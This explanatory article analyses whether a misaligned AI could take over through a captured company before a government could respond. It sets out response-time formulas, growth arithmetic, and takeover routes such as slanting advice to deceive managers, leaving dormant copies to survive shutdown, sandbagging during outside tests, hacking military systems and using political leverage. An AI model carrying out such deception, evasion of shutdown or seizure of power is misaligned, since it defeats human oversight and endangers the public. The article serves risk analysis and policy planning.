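# Could an AI take over through a company before governments could stop it?

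## A takeover through a company and the time a government needs to stop it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which an artificial intelligence gains lasting control over matters that people now decide for themselves. The concern is about misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Such an AI could take over through a company by using the firm's money, staff, contracts and computers to make itself impossible to dislodge. Courts, regulators, police or armed forces may or may not notice and act. Some people expect that this could happen within days or weeks. Others think that a company's dealings, and the buildings and power lines its computers need, are so visible that a government would notice before it was too late.

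A company is captured when a misaligned AI makes or steers its important decisions, whether or not its managers know. It could be a bank, a shipping line or a cloud provider. An AI developer is the obvious candidate because of internal deployment, which is the developer's use of a model in its own work before or without releasing it to customers. An internally deployed AI already works among the people and machines it would need for a takeover.

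### What a company gives an AI

A program that has copied itself onto a rented server can compute and send messages, but it cannot own the server or sign the lease. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that no AI system has legal personhood so far. The closest exception it identifies is the decentralised autonomous organisation, which runs partly on code and is recognised in law by Wyoming and the Marshall Islands, but the legal standing belongs to the organisation and not to any software inside it.

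From the day it is registered, a company can hold property in its own name, make enforceable contracts, sue and be sued. *How to Count AIs* (2026) lists these powers as the minimum for a new kind of legal entity it proposes to house AI agents, modeled on corporations, limited liability companies and trusts. These powers allow a company to open bank accounts, borrow money and buy from suppliers on invoice. Many American states also let limited liability companies keep their owners undisclosed, so a captured company could plausibly move assets into subsidiaries that no public register links to it.

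Through a company, an AI would have employees who can enter buildings, install hardware and vouch for a decision in person. The company's lawyers can contest a government order, and its lobbyists can try to influence the officials who might issue one. In the United States, the Constitution protects some of that political activity. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) cites *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), in which the Supreme Court affirmed that freedom of speech extends to corporations.

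A large technology company also has computing capacity under long contracts, which a lone program would have to steal or rent piecemeal. If the company sells some of that capacity, a shutdown would also hurt its customers. A hospital, a payroll firm and a tax office may all run on the same data centres as the AI. Even if nobody makes a threat, an official considering cutting the power would have to weigh the harm to the hospital and other customers.

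The cover a company provides may help an AI more than any of these advantages. Companies routinely buy chips, hire engineers, open foreign subsidiaries and lobby against bills. A company captured by an AI could do the same things to help it take over, and each step on its own would be lawful and unremarkable.

But a company also gives a government ways to intervene. It has an address, a register entry, accounts that a court can freeze, staff who can talk and, unlike a program loose on the internet, directors whom a government can summon. Blycha and colleagues describe how the law ties every corporation to identifiable people, because a corporation acts through a board and its officers can be personally liable for what they do on its behalf.

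### Deceived managers and delegated authority

An AI could steer a company in two ways. In the first, managers still sign everything, but the AI drafts the forecasts, compares the suppliers, writes the code and summarises the risks, and it slants this work so that the managers choose the options that serve its goals. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) observes that a corporation's decisions can ultimately be traced to human agents and shareholders. In this case, an investigator who followed the signatures would find human managers who had acted in good faith.

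In the second, the company has openly given the AI authority. The same work notes that electronic agents already conclude trades and negotiate digital contracts for people. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, explains why owners might go further. Corporate law encourages owners to delegate to managers because managers can adapt. A buyer ordered to pay a fixed price for raw materials, for example, would miss a fall in the market or fail to react to a rumour about the supplier. That reason for employing a manager is weaker where a machine can compute the right decision. Fagan adds that every corporation today still relies on some managerial discretion, but he expects companies to spin off some routines into separate entities that run on detailed written instructions. His example is an automated newsletter that gathers articles, mails them out and handles its own payments,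 and that would keep publishing even if the record of its owners disappeared.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition will favour firms that cede control to AI over those that insist on strict human oversight. They also argue that AI labour will be too fast, extensive and complex for people to oversee closely in any case. Their argument does not require a scheming AI, but it describes how firms might, for business reasons, give a misaligned AI powers that it would otherwise have to obtain by deceit.

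Outsiders who deal with the company would often have little reason to ask which of the two they are dealing with. A company is bound by what its agents do with actual authority. It is also bound when its own words or conduct led a third party to reasonably believe that an agent had authority, which lawyers call ostensible authority. How far these doctrines apply to autonomous software is unsettled, according to Blycha and colleagues, but tribunals have shown little patience with companies that deny responsibility for their software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. A Canadian tribunal called the submission remarkable and rejected it.

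Whether an AI gains control by deceit or by open delegation affects timing because it changes what would count as a warning. If the AI deceives people, a manager may uncover the lie, and can then raise the alarm and withdraw consent. If the company openly delegates to the AI, there may be no lie to find. Everyone can know that the AI runs procurement without knowing what it is procuring for. Real firms will often fall between the two cases. Blycha and colleagues understand that AI agents now work inside most organisations without the organisation's approval, and frequently without the directors' knowledge.

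### The stages on each side

A takeover through a company has three stages: a hidden phase, a visible phase and entrenchment. The hidden phase runs from the AI's first hostile step to the first sign that outsiders could act on. During this phase, the AI might place copies of itself with a supplier, or steer the company's purchases towards equipment it will want later. The visible phase starts with that sign, which might be an engineer's complaint with logs attached or an attack that investigators trace back to the company. It ends at entrenchment, when a government can no longer remove the AI without losses that it is unable or unwilling to accept.

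This definition of entrenchment is close to the definition of loss of control that Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. Under that definition, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher distinguishes these cases because a government can plan a response to the first but can only try to prevent the second. An AI that has captured a company may be entrenched in practice well before removing it becomes impossible. For example, a government may decline to remove the AI if doing so would shut down a third of the country's hospitals.

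The government has to notice, decide, obtain authority and execute. Noticing means that an official receives the sign and understands it. Deciding includes checking that the alarm is real, which Gruetzemacher lists as a separate step, verification, and describes as very challenging. Authority may come from a warrant, an emergency power or an injunction, which is a court order that requires or forbids an action. A judge can sometimes grant an injunction within hours or days, while the case continues. If no suitable power exists, someone has to create one. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House proposed in July 2026, would let authorities shut down an AI agent that had demonstrably gone rogue (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Execution covers physical and technical steps such as serving the order, freezing the accounts, cutting the network connection and entering the data centre.

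The response time is the time a government needs, after the first usable sign, to decide, obtain legal authority and carry out an action. A bank's routine query about an odd payment is not a usable sign if nobody could connect it with an AI. An engineer's report that explains what is happening is usable on the day it arrives, so if nobody reads it for a week, that week counts as part of the government's time to decide.

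### The race as a formula

Put all the times on one clock that starts with the AI's first hostile step. Let *e* be the time to entrenchment and *s* the time to the first usable sign, which is the length of the hidden phase. Let *d*, *a* and *x* be the times the government needs to decide, to obtain authority and to execute. The takeover outruns the government if

*e* < *s* + *d* + *a* + *x*

Security engineers have long used the same comparison. The security writer Winn Schwartau says a defence works if P > D + R, where P is the time it holds an attacker off, D is the time to detect the attack, and R is the time to react. In his example, robbers break a jeweller's window. The glass doesn't delay them, the alarm registers the break within a second, and the robbers expect the police to take two minutes, so the shop is exposed for 121 seconds. The owner's loss depends on how much they can carry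 off in that time. In the formula above, *e* corresponds to P, *s* to D, and the response time *d* + *a* + *x* to R.

The numbers in the table are illustrative; nobody has measured them. In the first two rows, entrenchment comes after 60 days, and the government needs 10 days to decide, 3 to obtain authority and 2 to execute.

| Time to entrenchment (*e*) | First usable sign (*s*) | Response time (*d* + *a* + *x*) | Government finishes | Result |
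|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | day 40 | 10 + 3 + 2 = 15 days | day 55 | in time, by 5 days |
| 60 days | day 50 | 10 + 3 + 2 = 15 days | day 65 | late, by 5 days |
| 60 days | day 50 | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 days | day 58 | in time, by 2 days |
| 14 days | day 0 | 10 + 3 + 2 = 15 days | day 15 | late, by 1 day |

With a response time of 15 days, a sign must appear by day 45 to be useful. The International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a text for designers of security at nuclear sites, calls the equivalent point on an intruder's path the critical detection point. This is the last detector that can alert guards in time for them to arrive before the intruder finishes. Detectors beyond it do not increase the chance of interrupting the theft.

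In the third row, the government decides in 3 days instead of 10, which makes up for a late warning. In the fourth, the AI needs only 14 days, which is less than the response time alone, so even perfect detection on the first day does not help. Better monitoring can therefore solve the problem only if *e* is longer than *d* + *a* + *x*.

The formula treats the five quantities as independent, but in a real contest they would not be. A captured company's lobbyists can lengthen *d*, its lawyers can lengthen *a*, and copies of the AI in other countries can lengthen *x*. Government preparation has the opposite effect. Gruetzemacher argues that officials will more readily authorise a shutdown if they know that the harm from it is manageable, which makes backup food, medicine and power supplies a defence against AI. Such backups shorten *d* and push *e* later, since entrenchment depends on how much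 harm a government will accept.

Delay can also cause further delay. Gruetzemacher sorts the measures into three classes. The mildest are limited to a single facility, the next affect whole cloud regions and networks, and the most severe shut down power and production, which could harm billions of people. Each step up requires a higher level of authority, and the last requires very high confidence that the threat is real. A government that misses the chance to close one data centre therefore faces a decision that is harder to make and takes longer to authorise.

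### Speed and strength

The formula deals only with interruption, which the International Training Course distinguishes from neutralisation. Interruption means that enough guards deploy to force a confrontation before the intruder has finished, and neutralisation means that they then stop the intruder for good.

A government could meet its deadline and still fail to stop the AI. For example, officers could enter the company's main data centre on day 55 and switch it off, but the AI might already have left dormant copies on machines that nobody has listed. Gruetzemacher warns that if the authorities lift their measures before they have removed the threat, they return to the situation before containment, except that the AI may have learned from the attempt. A government could also fail because it has nothing that could overcome the systems the AI controls.

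Entrenchment can also reverse, because it depends partly on how much damage a government is willing to accept, and that can change. A cabinet that refused to black out a region on day 60 might order it on day 90, after seeing what the AI did in between. Removing the AI would then do far more damage than it would have a month earlier, but it could still succeed as long as removal was still possible.

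### The fast view and the slow view

On the fast view, *e* is short and the hidden phase takes up most of it. Once AI systems do most of the research on AI, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in ability. The Planned Obsolescence blog post *Could a company overpower nations* describes how police and armed forces might come to rely wholly on the leading company's AI for protection, or how a company might keep its best system to itself and quickly develop advanced weapons. AI labour also reduces the number of people who have to know about a takeover plan. *AI-enabled coups* points out that AI systems could build autonomous weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle. These two works, like AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, are mainly about people who use AI to seize power. Holders of the fast view apply the same reasoning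 to a misaligned AI, which might not need any human to know the plan. A government could then receive its first usable sign a few days before entrenchment, or after it.

On the slow view, *s* is short and *e* is long. A company acts through payments, contracts, hires and permits, and most of these leave a record with somebody outside the firm, such as a bank, a supplier, an auditor or a grid operator. Data centres, power plants and factories take months or years to build and are easy to see, and employees talk to people outside the firm. The company's property and accounts depend on courts and registries that the state runs, so for a long time the AI would need the cooperation of institutions that could stop it. IST's *Q&A* (2026), an interview published by the Institute for Security and Technology, discusses loss of control over AI in general rather than through companies, but it similarly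 suggests that such a loss would probably not happen overnight and would come as bankruptcy does in Hemingway's novel, gradually and then suddenly. On this view, a government that took weeks to decide would still have time to act, and an AI that tried to hurry would be noticed sooner.

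## Arguments about how fast a company could gain decisive power

Any company that an AI might capture starts with far less force than the state it operates in. Anyone who expects a takeover within weeks has to explain how the company could make up that difference before the government reacts. Some writers expect a sudden gap in AI ability. Others point to compounding economic growth or the state's dependence on the company's products. Most of these writers are discussing how a human chief executive or a whole country could gain power, rather than an AI acting through a company.

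### A lead of a few months

Ajeya Cotra argues on Planned Obsolescence that a lead of a few months, which makes little difference today, could matter much more once AI can do AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for about two years, and ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable. Suppose one of these companies is three months ahead when its AI becomes as good at AI research as its human researchers. The AI would then speed up the research that produces its successor, so the company would make much more progress in three months than it did before. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that it would soon have AI vastly more powerful than anyone else's.

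The size of the gap depends on how much research speeds up. If research runs *k* times faster, a three-month lead is worth 3*k* months of progress at the old pace. That is six months if the pace doubles, two and a half years if it rises tenfold, and 25 years if it rises a hundredfold. This calculation assumes that competitors cannot buy, copy or steal the better system, and that research doesn't run into some other limit, such as a shortage of chips.

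Cotra next argues that defenders need AI too. AI systems can now find so many flaws in important software that developers need AI to patch them fast enough. She expects something similar with fraud, propaganda and armed drones, where auditors and police would need AI to keep up with other people's AI. If only one company's system is good enough, the state has to depend on that company for protection, even though it may also need to restrain the company.

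The two steps would probably happen at very different speeds. Research can accelerate inside one company's data centres, but an army normally takes years to buy a system, test it and connect it to important equipment. An AI that had to make the army dependent on it by hostile means could therefore not take over in weeks. But officials could install the AI over several years for their own good reasons, and it might then have little left to do by the time it took its first hostile step.

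Competing AIs may not protect the state either. Cotra points out that developers are likely to train their systems in broadly similar ways. If the AIs running the American and Chinese militaries were both misaligned, they might cooperate against both governments, even if their goals differed.

Cotra proposes two rules. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, and they would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop a chief executive from secretly changing that training. A third party would verify compliance with both rules. The first rule would narrow the gap between a company and everyone else, which helps against a power-hungry executive. It helps less against a misaligned AI whose goals nobody has discovered, because customers would install that AI in more places. She is wary of a third idea, keeping several companies at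 the same level, because a tighter race leaves each company less time for safety work.

### Escape velocity

Cotra says little about what everyone else does while the leader pulls ahead. The 2026 post *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* addresses this. It describes a would-be hegemon by how much power it has and how fast it gains more, and the others by their combined power and their "coalescability", or propensity to join forces. In this account, the hegemon wins if it reaches "escape velocity", the threshold at which its power becomes self-sustaining, before the others can recognise the threat, coordinate and act.

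The post contains no equations, but a simple version is easy to write down. Let *P* be the company's present power, *C* the power of the coalition that could form against it, and *τ* the time in which the company's power doubles. The company draws level after

*τ* × log₂(*C* / *P*)

If a company has one sixty-fourth of the coalition's power and doubles its own power every two months, it needs six doublings, or a year, to catch up. A coalition that forms in nine months stops it. If the company's power doubles every month, it catches up in six months, before that coalition has formed.

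The historical examples in the post are Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan. Each expanded faster than its opponents could coordinate, then slowed down, which gave them time to unite. The alliance of the United States and the Soviet Union against Germany is the post's best evidence that even bitter rivals will join forces against a common enemy. But these countries sent armies across borders, so everyone knew who the enemy was. A captured company that grew quickly would look like a successful business. Competitors might cut their prices and regulators might open an antitrust case, but neither would be responding to a misaligned AI.

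The post's main evidence that such speeds are possible is Anthropic's revenue, which rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $47 billion in five months, doubling every 2.1 months. World output is about $100 trillion a year. If Anthropic's revenue kept doubling at that pace and the rest of the world economy stood still, it would reach half of world output after about 23 more months. In the post's own scenario, a company takes just under four years to grow from $10 billion in revenue to tens of trillions. The timescale is therefore still years, even in one of the boldest published arguments about a single company. Revenue also overstates power, since customers can leave and courts can freeze accounts.

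According to the post, resistance may already have begun. It cites a price war started by Meta, the largest AI companies' joint support for open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), and the American government's disputes with Anthropic. Some of this could equally be ordinary competition.

Two replies under the post are relevant to a misaligned AI. Large organisations usually become harder to run as they grow, because people have to coordinate and cannot fully trust one another. One reader argues that copies of the same AI could coordinate much better than people can, so this problem might not limit the growth of a company staffed by them. Another doubts that the winner of a very fast transition would be human in any sense, in which case the chief executive would be one of the people the AI had to overcome.

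### Exclusive access

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, explains how a few people could gain control of AI abilities that nobody else has. Competition could weaken because training costs rise, because the first company to automate its research gains a large lead, or because a government merges AI projects. Fewer people inside the leading company could also have access. Management might restrict the most dangerous abilities on security grounds while the chief executive keeps access, and AI might replace the researchers who need access today.

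Such a group could probably also hide its AI's capabilities. When the paper appeared, no law required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. A model secretly loyal to the group could underperform on purpose when outsiders tested it. Meanwhile, the AI could do a month's or a year's worth of thinking in a day. The paper estimates that one project's AI could put more mental work into military research in a few months than the rest of the world does in a decade.

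A misaligned AI wouldn't need anyone to grant it exclusive access, because the abilities would be its own. In other respects it would be in a weaker position than a chief executive, who can order staff to switch off the monitoring or demand more computers for a private project. The AI would have to deceive the people who do these things, or wait until they had delegated the work. The paper also notes that a leader might stage a coup with AI systems that are themselves deceptively misaligned, and that the coup might succeed until the AIs took power for themselves.

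### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A company could in principle become dominant without hacking or fighting anyone. Tom Davidson examines this in an appendix to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, which is mainly about countries.

Countries' output has recently doubled about every 30 years. When all economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their sizes stays constant. Davidson thinks this would change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can automate both mental and physical work. An economy could then spend its output on chips and robots, which would supply more labour and produce more output, so growth would keep accelerating. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect such an acceleration.

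When growth accelerates, an economy that stays the same number of years ahead of another becomes larger relative to it. Suppose one country's economy is 50% larger than another's and both grow at 3% a year, which puts the leader about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same growth path until output doubles every two years, the leader will still be 14 years ahead, but that lead will equal seven doublings, making its economy 128 times larger.

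Davidson considers several objections. If other countries trade among themselves, they count as one large economy, so the leader has to start with more than half of world output. No country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade would be expensive, although he thinks a leader might accept the loss for a short time. He is most convinced by the objection that technology spreads. Other countries can take apart the leader's products, hire its people, steal its designs or train their own models on its outputs. Preventing much of this would take a large, well-coordinated government effort.

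In the appendix, a company first gains a monopoly on frontier AI. It might do this by automating its research first and then buying up most of the world's AI chips, by lobbying for rules that hurt its competitors, or by sabotaging them. While the monopoly lasts, the company fights antitrust cases in court and tries to make the government dependent on its services. It then has to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital, meaning the machines, buildings and equipment that production requires. Davidson estimates that the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of it, or four times world output of about $100 trillion.

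Nobody could buy that much. Davidson generously assumes the company has $1 trillion of capital and nine months to expand it before a competitor catches up. If factories and robots could build copies of themselves every month, nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. He would bet against monthly doubling immediately after AGI, when he expects physical capital to double about once a year. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

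He later added a note saying he now thinks the relevant AI is the one the company would have just after a software intelligence explosion, a burst of rapid progress from better algorithms rather than more chips. He considers a fast enough doubling more plausible with that AI. His overall view in the appendix is that a single company could plausibly outgrow the world but probably wouldn't.

The same arithmetic works for shares of output. If a company produces a share *s* of world output and everyone else's output stays constant, the company's output has to double log₂((1 − *s*) / *s*) times to reach half of the world total.

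| Starting share of world output | Doublings needed | One doubling a year | One a month | One a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 10 years | 10 months | 10 weeks |
| 1% | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 6.6 months | 6.6 weeks |
| 10% | 3.2 | 3.2 years | 3.2 months | 3.2 weeks |

The table is based on two assumptions that favour the company. It starts the company at 1 per cent of world output, which is about $1 trillion a year, roughly twenty times the revenue that the escape-velocity post reports for Anthropic. It also holds the rest of the world's output constant, but that output would grow too if others had access to similar AI. If the company's output doubled every year and everyone else's doubled every two years, the 6.6 years would become 13.3.

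To get from 1% to half of world output within two weeks, a company would have to double its output every two days. Davidson thinks that physical infrastructure could eventually double within weeks, at the limit of what technology allows, but even that would be too slow. A company is therefore unlikely to take over within days or weeks through economic growth. But an AI could become too damaging to remove with far less than half of world output.

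### Competitors and suppliers

The weakest part of Davidson's calculation is how long the company's monopoly would last, and his post set off a dispute about this. To grow from $1 trillion to $400 trillion, the company's capital must double 8.6 times. That means doubling about every 32 days if the monopoly lasts nine months, every 21 days if it lasts six months, and every 11 days if it lasts three months. Three months is closer to the gaps that Cotra describes between the leading companies.

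The company might therefore try to hold its competitors back. A critic of Davidson's conclusion thought that even a company with a three-month lead would plausibly do so, since companies break the law when they expect to get away with it. If there were a sense of national emergency, the company might also persuade the government to merge all American AI projects into one to stay ahead of China, with the company's own AI running on most of the computers. The reply was that cyberattacks on competitors are plainly illegal and may be detected, that legislation is slow, and that governments dislike monopolies on critical technology. The company's leaders might also lose their jobs in a merger under government control.

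A misaligned AI might care less about some of these deterrents than a chief executive would, because nobody can send it to prison. Detection could still ruin its plan. If the company attacked a competitor to gain time, the attack might give the government its first usable warning.

Suppliers are a separate obstacle. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Either could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the next AI company. Davidson's critic suggested that the leading AI company could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its employees or pay its suppliers to deliver elsewhere. But some of ASML's knowledge is on machines without an internet connection, or only in its engineers' heads. Its factories also contain many years of its suppliers' output, so building a replacement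 would take months even with much better AI.

Suppliers such as ASML have a strong bargaining position only if another buyer will come along soon. If the leader can keep everyone else from building similar AI for years, ASML gains little by waiting. Successful sabotage of competitors would therefore also weaken the suppliers.

### What could happen within weeks

The routes that might be fast enough use systems other people have already built. *AI-enabled coups* describes four ways to seize power with military AI, and three of them require that the armed forces have already deployed fully autonomous weapons. In those three, the weapons are hacked, have a hidden loyalty, or answer to one person because their designers got the command structure wrong. The fourth, a rapid and secret build-up of new forces, can begin without such weapons.

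| Route | What must already exist | What could then take days or weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking military systems | Many autonomous weapons with shared flaws, and an AI far better at hacking than the defenders | Disabling some weapons and taking over others |
| Hidden goals in military AI | Weapons or advisory systems that the AI helped to design and the state has accepted | Acting on those goals everywhere at once |
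| New weapons | Factories, robots and materials under the company's control | Making and using weapons that the AI has already designed |
| Political leverage | Ministries, banks or hospitals that cannot work without the company's AI | Threatening to withdraw it, or giving slanted advice |

Hacking needs the least physical preparation by the company. One attack might also reach much of the arsenal, because a single project's AI may have designed most of the systems and reused software across them. Control of a fraction of the armed forces could be enough. The paper notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest from intervening. Armed forces have not yet deployed weapons of this kind widely enough for hacking to work, so when it becomes viable depends on what they buy.

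Disabling weapons is also easier than using them to hold power. A human plotter who had disabled an army's weapons for a week could declare himself president and hope that officials obeyed. A misaligned AI would have to find people willing to obey it, pose as a legitimate superior, or control enough machines to do without people. But it may not need to govern. If it only wants to prevent its removal, a week might be enough to copy itself to other computers and make a shutdown much harder.

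Better AI could shorten the design of new weapons from years to days, but people or machines would still have to make and assemble the parts. In the paper's example, a company first spends a long time lawfully raising trillions of dollars and building a huge base of factories and general-purpose robots. It produces an army of small drones only when the government tries to break it up, and it can attack quickly because the factories and robots are already in place.

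Davidson's critic thought a shortcut was possible. He put the chance at between 5% and 50% that a very large number of superintelligent AIs, each far more capable than any human expert, could design tiny self-replicating machines in under three months by running experiments in thousands of laboratories around the world. This is speculation about a technology nobody has built. The experiments would also involve many outsiders, any of whom might ask what the work was for.

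A company could gain political leverage within days only if the country already depended on its AI. If the AI ran hospitals or payments, for example, the company could threaten to switch it off as soon as the government acted. Officials who recognised the threat would then have a warning they could use. The company could also use AI for lobbying, targeted propaganda or finding gaps in the law, as *AI-enabled coups* describes for human leaders. These methods would take longer because elections, appointments and legislation follow their own schedules, and an AI can't make a parliament sit much sooner than its members want to.

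A short final stage seems possible on several of these routes, but each takes months or years of preparation. If people do that preparation themselves, for commercial or military reasons, there may be nothing hostile to find until the last weeks.

### The state's advantages

Seth Herd makes the simplest case against a company gaining decisive power in a short post, *Governments will take control of AGI before it's ASI, right?* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Governments don't have to build AGI to control it, because they have a monopoly on force. A few armed officers can go to the company's office and announce that the government wants a say in every important decision. Herd admits that politicians may be too ignorant of technology to see what is coming, but he doesn't believe that everyone in national security would miss it. If the company moved abroad, officers from its new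 country would come instead.

Forethought reaches a similar conclusion in a work-in-progress note comparing the kinds of organisation that might build AGI first. It thinks the first to do so could become a de facto world government, but considers a private company the least likely to succeed. Unlike a government project, a company is subject to a government that starts with far more hard power, can monitor what the company does, and can take it over by force once the company's growing strength is clear.

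A company that wanted to match a state would also find its growth hard to hide, because it would be competing with others for money, chips, energy and factories. Physical growth would be slow too, if Davidson is right that capital would double about once a year after AGI. Customers take time to adopt new technology, and regulators can delay them further. The government would then have several years and many opportunities to intervene.

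But the argument depends on officials seeing the growth as a threat. They might instead see a national champion that pays taxes, equips the army and keeps the country ahead of its rivals, and they might have good reason to. The more useful the company became, the more the country would lose by intervening. Davidson expects a company in this position to make this point to the government.

A reply to Herd's post argues that technology companies have power over politicians, who know that the companies can show voters more bad news about one candidate and more good news about another. It adds that a government would have to prepare a seizure in secret while its staff used the companies' own email and messaging services, where an AI could piece the plan together. Herd answered that this may be true of Google and Meta but not of OpenAI or Anthropic, which do not control media. He said he was no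 legal expert, but he thought existing security laws would probably be enough, so there would be little need for secret legislation.

Herd's argument faces a harder problem if the AI is misaligned, because he assumes that people can still control the AI and asks which people will. Officers who demand a say in a captured company's decisions might take control of its management and leave the AI running. They might even move it onto government computers for military use. This would give the state control of the company but leave the AI in a stronger position. Armed officers help only if somebody has told them that the AI is the problem and that they should switch it off.

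### How fast AI research was accelerating in late 2026

Most arguments that a company could gain decisive power quickly depend on AI speeding up AI research by a large factor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gave some figures on how much of this research AI was doing at the company. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. It had not reached AL5 in any of the areas measured.

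The Financial Express article *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that by August, AI agents directed by Anthropic's staff were working about six times as many hours as the staff, and 19 times as many in its research organisations.

These figures show who does the work, but not how much faster it gets done. If AI did 90% of a project instantly and people took their usual time over the remaining 10%, the project would take a tenth as long, and improving the AI's performance on its part would not shorten it further. Something like this had already happened at Anthropic, where human review of code had become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions two weaknesses in the index, the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate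 AI's work.

Direct estimates of the pace of progress are very sensitive to method. Anthropic fitted a trend line to its models' scores on a capabilities index, which combines many tests, and checked whether the line had become steeper. *Over eight months of progress in two* points out that the result depends heavily on when the change is assumed to have begun. Progress became 1.86 times faster if the change began with the model Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times faster if it began with the next one, Opus 4.6, though the second figure relies on very few models released within about two months.

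METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since made a more thorough attempt, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR concluded Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with much uncertainty, and found that Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

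The true figure may be lower, because the index that METR used covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may have improved more than elsewhere, and because the earlier period may have been unusually slow. However, further automation could raise the pace soon. Readers cannot judge for themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors.

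If AI progress were twice as fast, Cotra's three-month lead would equal six months of progress at the old pace. That would be a real advantage in hacking or sales, but far short of AI that a government could not defend against. A gap that large would require the pace to keep rising, and researchers have tried to work out when it would.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if it keeps getting faster without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or training computers. Their basic model follows algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which rises when developers need less computing to reach the same capability. Past progress affects new progress in two ways. It makes the next discovery easier or harder to find, and it produces more capable AI, *C*, which helps with the research. Progress accelerates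 by itself if

*ε*₁ + *ε*₂ × *ε*₃ > 1

Each *ε* is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. *ε*₁ is the direct effect of *A* on the rate at which *A* improves, *ε*₂ is the effect of AI capability on that rate, and *ε*₃ is the effect of *A* on capability. Suppose, for illustration, that the three are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The sum is then 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8, so AI helps with research but each round adds proportionally less than the last. If AI became more useful to researchers and *ε*₂ rose to 0.8, the sum would be 0.4 + (0.8 × 0.8) = 1.04 and progress would accelerate. A modest change in how much AI helps can therefore move the system from one pattern to the other.

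From the available data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents arrived. They conclude that a self-sustaining acceleration was probably not under way in September 2026, but they find ample evidence that the figure has been rising and do not rule out such an acceleration in the near future. Their calculation is compatible with METR's finding, since AI can double the pace of research without making it accelerate indefinitely.

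Even if the condition held for a while, bottlenecks could end it. Estimates for 2024 suggest that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went into experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a company had a hundred times more AI researchers, they might have to share the same chips for this work. Some gains are also limited. If training depends on two processes that cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls only by half. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress is fast on the parts where AI helps most and then stalls on the rest.

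They also separate narrow abilities, such as improving code whose performance a computer can check, from the broad abilities that much of the economy needs. AI could become superhuman at making AI more efficient without becoming much better at running a factory or persuading a parliament. A narrow acceleration might therefore help a captured company more with hacking than with building weapons or steering politicians. An attacker can usually test whether an attack works, while the other two routes rely much more on broad abilities that might not improve.

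Outsiders may not know in time which of these patterns is under way. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Almost all the evidence comes from what the companies choose to release.

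## Written scenarios and war games

Several writers have created fictional timelines that include the people who would have to stop a company's AI. Estimates of how fast the AI might improve leave those people out. The writers specify what a safety team finds in September, what a newspaper prints in October and how a committee then votes, so a reader can work out how long the government has to act.

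Scenario writers invent their dates, however carefully. A scenario can show that a story is consistent, or that it works only if somebody makes a strange choice, but it can't show how likely the story is. If a writer makes ten independent choices and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares included a takeover story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they warn that the story isn't a prediction and that readers shouldn't fixate on one narrative. A takeover could still be likely even if each particular story is unlikely, because many different stories could end in one.

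### Three fictional takeovers

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. It has two endings. In the one they wrote first, OpenBrain keeps racing and its AI takes over.

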